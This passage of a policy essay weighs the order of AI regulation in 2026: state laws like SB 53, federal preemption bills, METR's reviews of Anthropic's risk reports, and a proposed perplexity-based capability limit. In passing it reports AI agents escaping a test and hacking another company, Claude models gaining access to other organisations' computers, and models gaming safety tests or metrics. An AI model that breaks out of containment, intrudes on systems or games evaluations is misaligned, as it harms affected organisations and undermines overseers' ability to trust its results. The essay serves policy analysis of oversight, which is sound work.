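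- The FRONTIER Act, which some of the same members introduced in July, would set uniform national standards for transparency, audits and incident reports. Its sponsors wanted to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).
- Senate negotiators discussed a bill in September that would give developers a duty to design against catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that it would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published a text.

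The state laws seem to have helped create this demand for federal rules, because companies that face different laws have reason to prefer a single one. The terms also improved for supporters of regulation. In 2025, the House offered the states nothing for giving up their laws, but by September 2026 senators were discussing a power to block models. AI also advanced over that time, and in July OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked another company. These events could have led to stronger proposals even without the state laws.

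A federal law could still leave the states with weaker rules than they have now, as the cigarette laws did. In October, a draft bill written by Anthropic leaked. Mowshowitz judged it stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. He wasn't sure it was better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, objected that the bill would make it very hard for the government to block a model. Anthropic had supported SB 53, so its draft suggests that a company can sincerely back a first rule and still want the next one to limit what states may do.

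Congress had passed none of these proposals by the November elections, in which Democrats won both houses. Any bills not passed before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse. According to the newsletter Transformer, strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature.

### Does disclosure produce pressure?

Disclosure rules can lead to stricter rules only if somebody uses the information. SB 53 is not yet much of a test of this, because companies report incidents to the state in confidence and the first anonymised public summary is due in 2027. A voluntary arrangement between Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is a better test.

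In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report. It agreed that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but thought the report didn't support that conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a small survey about how its staff used the model, and had counted a missing answer as negative. METR expected Anthropic to correct the public version. This is the clearest direct response in the record, and it improved the report without changing what Anthropic built.

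The next review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's (2026) *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, was more troubling. They examined Anthropic's claim that as of July 2026 its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, a reason that weakens as models improve. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

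Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted this review, but did neither. However, Jurkovic and colleagues had seen only the internal version of the report, and described their review as relatively lightweight.

METR soon had much better access. Akinai (2026) reported in the Japanese news outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun that Anthropic had given six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team, along with company hardware and office space. Publishing the review didn't cause this change, because Anthropic announced it on 15 October, five days before the review came out, and Amodei had promised such access in September. Earlier contact between the two organisations may have contributed.

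METR published two more reports on 5 November. In one, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models had been low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The table of contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an update to the company's threshold for automated research, so Anthropic was assessing itself against a threshold it could also change.

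The other report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), drew on extensive internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

This report did produce pressure. Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons' business committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask for an unredacted copy. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White summarised METR's finding that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up. White conceded that the redactions made METR's work hard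 to check, but said the missing information could help other developers move faster. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that this reasoning reinforced concerns about companies putting competition before public safety, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

In September, however, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee was already planning to ask four companies whether safety tests should be compulsory, as its *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) shows. After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, the chair of the Commons science committee had asked the government in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) whether voluntary commitments were still enough. These letters suggest that the incidents did more than the risk reports to start the pressure for stronger rules. METR's report then gave Byrne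 something specific to demand.

So far, this pressure has led to demands for more disclosure but no new British law. In September the minister for AI, Narayan (2026), told Byrne only that the government was still considering the full range of interventions.

Preparing evidence for an outsider, METR, also exposed a gap in Anthropic's own checks before METR had reached any conclusion. In July, Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' security tests and reported three cases in which Claude had gained access to other organisations' computers. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

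Byrne could ask Anthropic for an unredacted report only because Anthropic had let METR produce one. A company that refuses such access has less to explain, so voluntary disclosure can put the more open company at a disadvantage. A legal duty that covers every large developer would reduce this problem, as long as the law also defines what developers may withhold.

### What should come first

Researchers and campaigners disagree about which measures should come first, partly because they disagree about how much anyone knows. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* argues that early choices about a technology's design and governance can persist for a long time, and uses the early internet as an example. This is a reason to regulate before companies and customers settle into habits that are hard to change, but also a reason for caution, since a badly designed first rule may persist too.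 The report favours transparency and outside evaluation partly because they would give later lawmakers better evidence.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues more strongly that openness should come first. Cotra thinks outside verification and audits are valuable but fears that people are putting them before the groundwork. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control, and companies seldom make claims precise enough for an outsider to verify. A model may also do well on a safety test because its training taught it to game that test. In Cotra's view, safety standards can't develop while they depend on judgements that outsiders can't examine.

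In 2028, an auditor in Illinois may be able to check whether a company followed its own framework, but a company can pass such an audit by promising little. Three years of published evidence might lead to a stricter standard. The audits might also show what a standard should contain, so requiring them before one exists isn't necessarily a mistake.

Other critics think modest measures give false comfort. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR isn't one, because it has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that governments place in banks, but Gyges objects that a bank can't dismiss its regulator. Gyges also says that presenting METR as a real check looks like an attempt to evade oversight.

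People can make the same argument against strict laws. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he wrote that a law covering only the largest models might give the public "a false sense of security". It is therefore hard to tell from the phrase alone whether a critic wants a stronger rule or none.

Some people want to skip the small steps. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, calls for an internationally enforced halt to the development of superintelligence. In November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that they relied on California's laws against unfair business practices and cited company leaders' own warnings. Those warnings are a form of disclosure too, and the nonprofits used them to seek a much stronger measure than the leaders had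 proposed.

If the false-comfort argument is right, pressure for stronger rules should fall after a pledge or a mild law. That hasn't happened yet. Byrne's demands grew sharper after Anthropic gave METR more access, and proposals in Congress became stricter after the states acted. This is only weak evidence against absorption, because the July incidents raised the pressure and may have hidden a calming effect.

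In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and to be transformative, but argue that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. They therefore urge governments to reform institutions, rather than either defend the status quo or prepare for superintelligence to remake society. They call society's resilience the most neglected defence. A hospital that can keep working through a cyberattack, for example, is safer whether the attacker used a frontier model or an older one, so people can build this kind of resilience without first agreeing how dangerous the next model will be.

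### Agreed limits and a yardstick

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Like the Montreal Protocol, the proposal combines a limit with a procedure for changing it, but each step would allow more of the dangerous capability rather than less.

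The Next Web reported that their suggested yardstick, which came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity. This measures how well a model predicts text, and in a simple case it is

perplexity = 1 / p

where p is the probability that the model gives to the word that actually comes next. If p is always one quarter, perplexity is 4. If training raises p to one half, perplexity falls to 2, so a lower number means a better predictor.

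Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own figures and an offer to collaborate. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success. If the limit were a perplexity of 3, a company whose model had reached it could stop improving the model's predictions and use its computing power to teach the model to write software or run experiments. The model would become more capable, but its perplexity could stay at 3.

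A limit on AI needs a measure that is almost as hard to manipulate as a count of tonnes of CFCs. Otherwise, companies might meet the limit while the risk keeps growing, and the agreement could then reduce the pressure for a better agreement. Several imperfect measures would be harder to game than perplexity alone, but they would give companies more to argue about.

### How the remaining time changes the order

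SB 53 became law in September 2025, and Illinois' audits begin in 2028, about 27 months later. If it takes that long to get from one rule to a stronger one in operation, each period in the earlier deadline example would last roughly 27 months. With the invented odds in that example, a helpful small step broke even when about three periods remained, which would be almost seven years.

By this reasoning, someone who expects people to lose control of AI within three years should press for a halt or a binding limit now, even if transparency laws help later reform. If they expect the danger in 15 years, they have time to publish evidence, develop standards from it, and then require audits. Cotra reports that some researchers and industry leaders consider the risk urgent enough to slow development soon, which puts many of them closer to the three-year view.

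The result depends on how the interval between laws is measured. Illinois passed its law ten months after California, and three intervals of that length would take two and a half years. A small step could then be worthwhile even with a three-year deadline, if a signed law is enough and nobody has to wait for the audits. A serious incident might shorten the interval, while a federal ban on state rules would lengthen it.

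The six questions for judging a measure give mixed answers for three of the current rules:

| Question | California, SB 53 | Illinois, SB 315 | EU duties for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains from the next step? | Evaluators and developers that are already open, though all large developers would face more costs | Auditors, and developers that would pass a stricter audit | Firms that prepared early, though many others gain from delay |
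| Will the remaining problem stay visible? | Partly. Frameworks are public, but incident reports are not | It depends on how much of each audit becomes public | Less so until the duties apply |
| Does it include review and tightening? | Officials recommend updated definitions each year, but lawmakers must adopt them | Audits recur yearly and can expose weak rules | The Commission reviews the list of high-risk uses and can add to it |
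| What capacity does it create? | Officials gain incident data | A profession of AI auditors could form | National regulators and technical standards |
| How hard is it to reverse? | A later legislature or Congress could override it | The same | Repeal would be slow, but lawmakers moved the dates |
| Is there time for later attempts? | It already applies | The first audits come in 2028 | Most duties start in December 2027 |

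SB 315 has the most potential to lead to a stronger rule, because regular audits would train auditors and reveal problems that companies would not choose to publish. It also depends most on later decisions about what auditors check and disclose. SB 53 has less potential, but it is already working. The EU's duties cover much more of ordinary life than either, but the delay makes them the least useful to anyone who thinks little time is left.

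### A further step to structural risk

Most of the rules for frontier AI address catastrophic accidents and misuse. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Gradual disempowerment involves no single incident. If 10,000 offices each let software take over a few more decisions every year, none would have anything to report under SB 53, however much influence people lost overall.

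The EU's duties for high-risk systems come closer, because they require human oversight of AI in hiring, credit and other everyday decisions. The Digital Omnibus postponed these duties, so Europe has no record yet of whether such oversight preserves people's influence or whether people simply approve what the software recommends.

Rules meant to prevent catastrophe could still produce information relevant to structural risk. METR studied how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research because faster progress could be dangerous, but the work is also relevant to how much people still direct that research. In criticizing Anthropic, Calvin notes that Claude now "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI development tasks. This measure is similar to the share of decisions that *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests tracking, but it covers only one kind of work at one company and doesn't show how much control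 people keep over the tasks Claude leads.

Showing that the chain goes further would take different evidence. New York's new office might, for example, start collecting similar figures from other employers, or a legislature might use the figures to justify reserving some decisions for people. Researchers would then need to check whether states with frontier AI laws took such steps sooner than similar states without them, and whether those steps helped people keep more influence.
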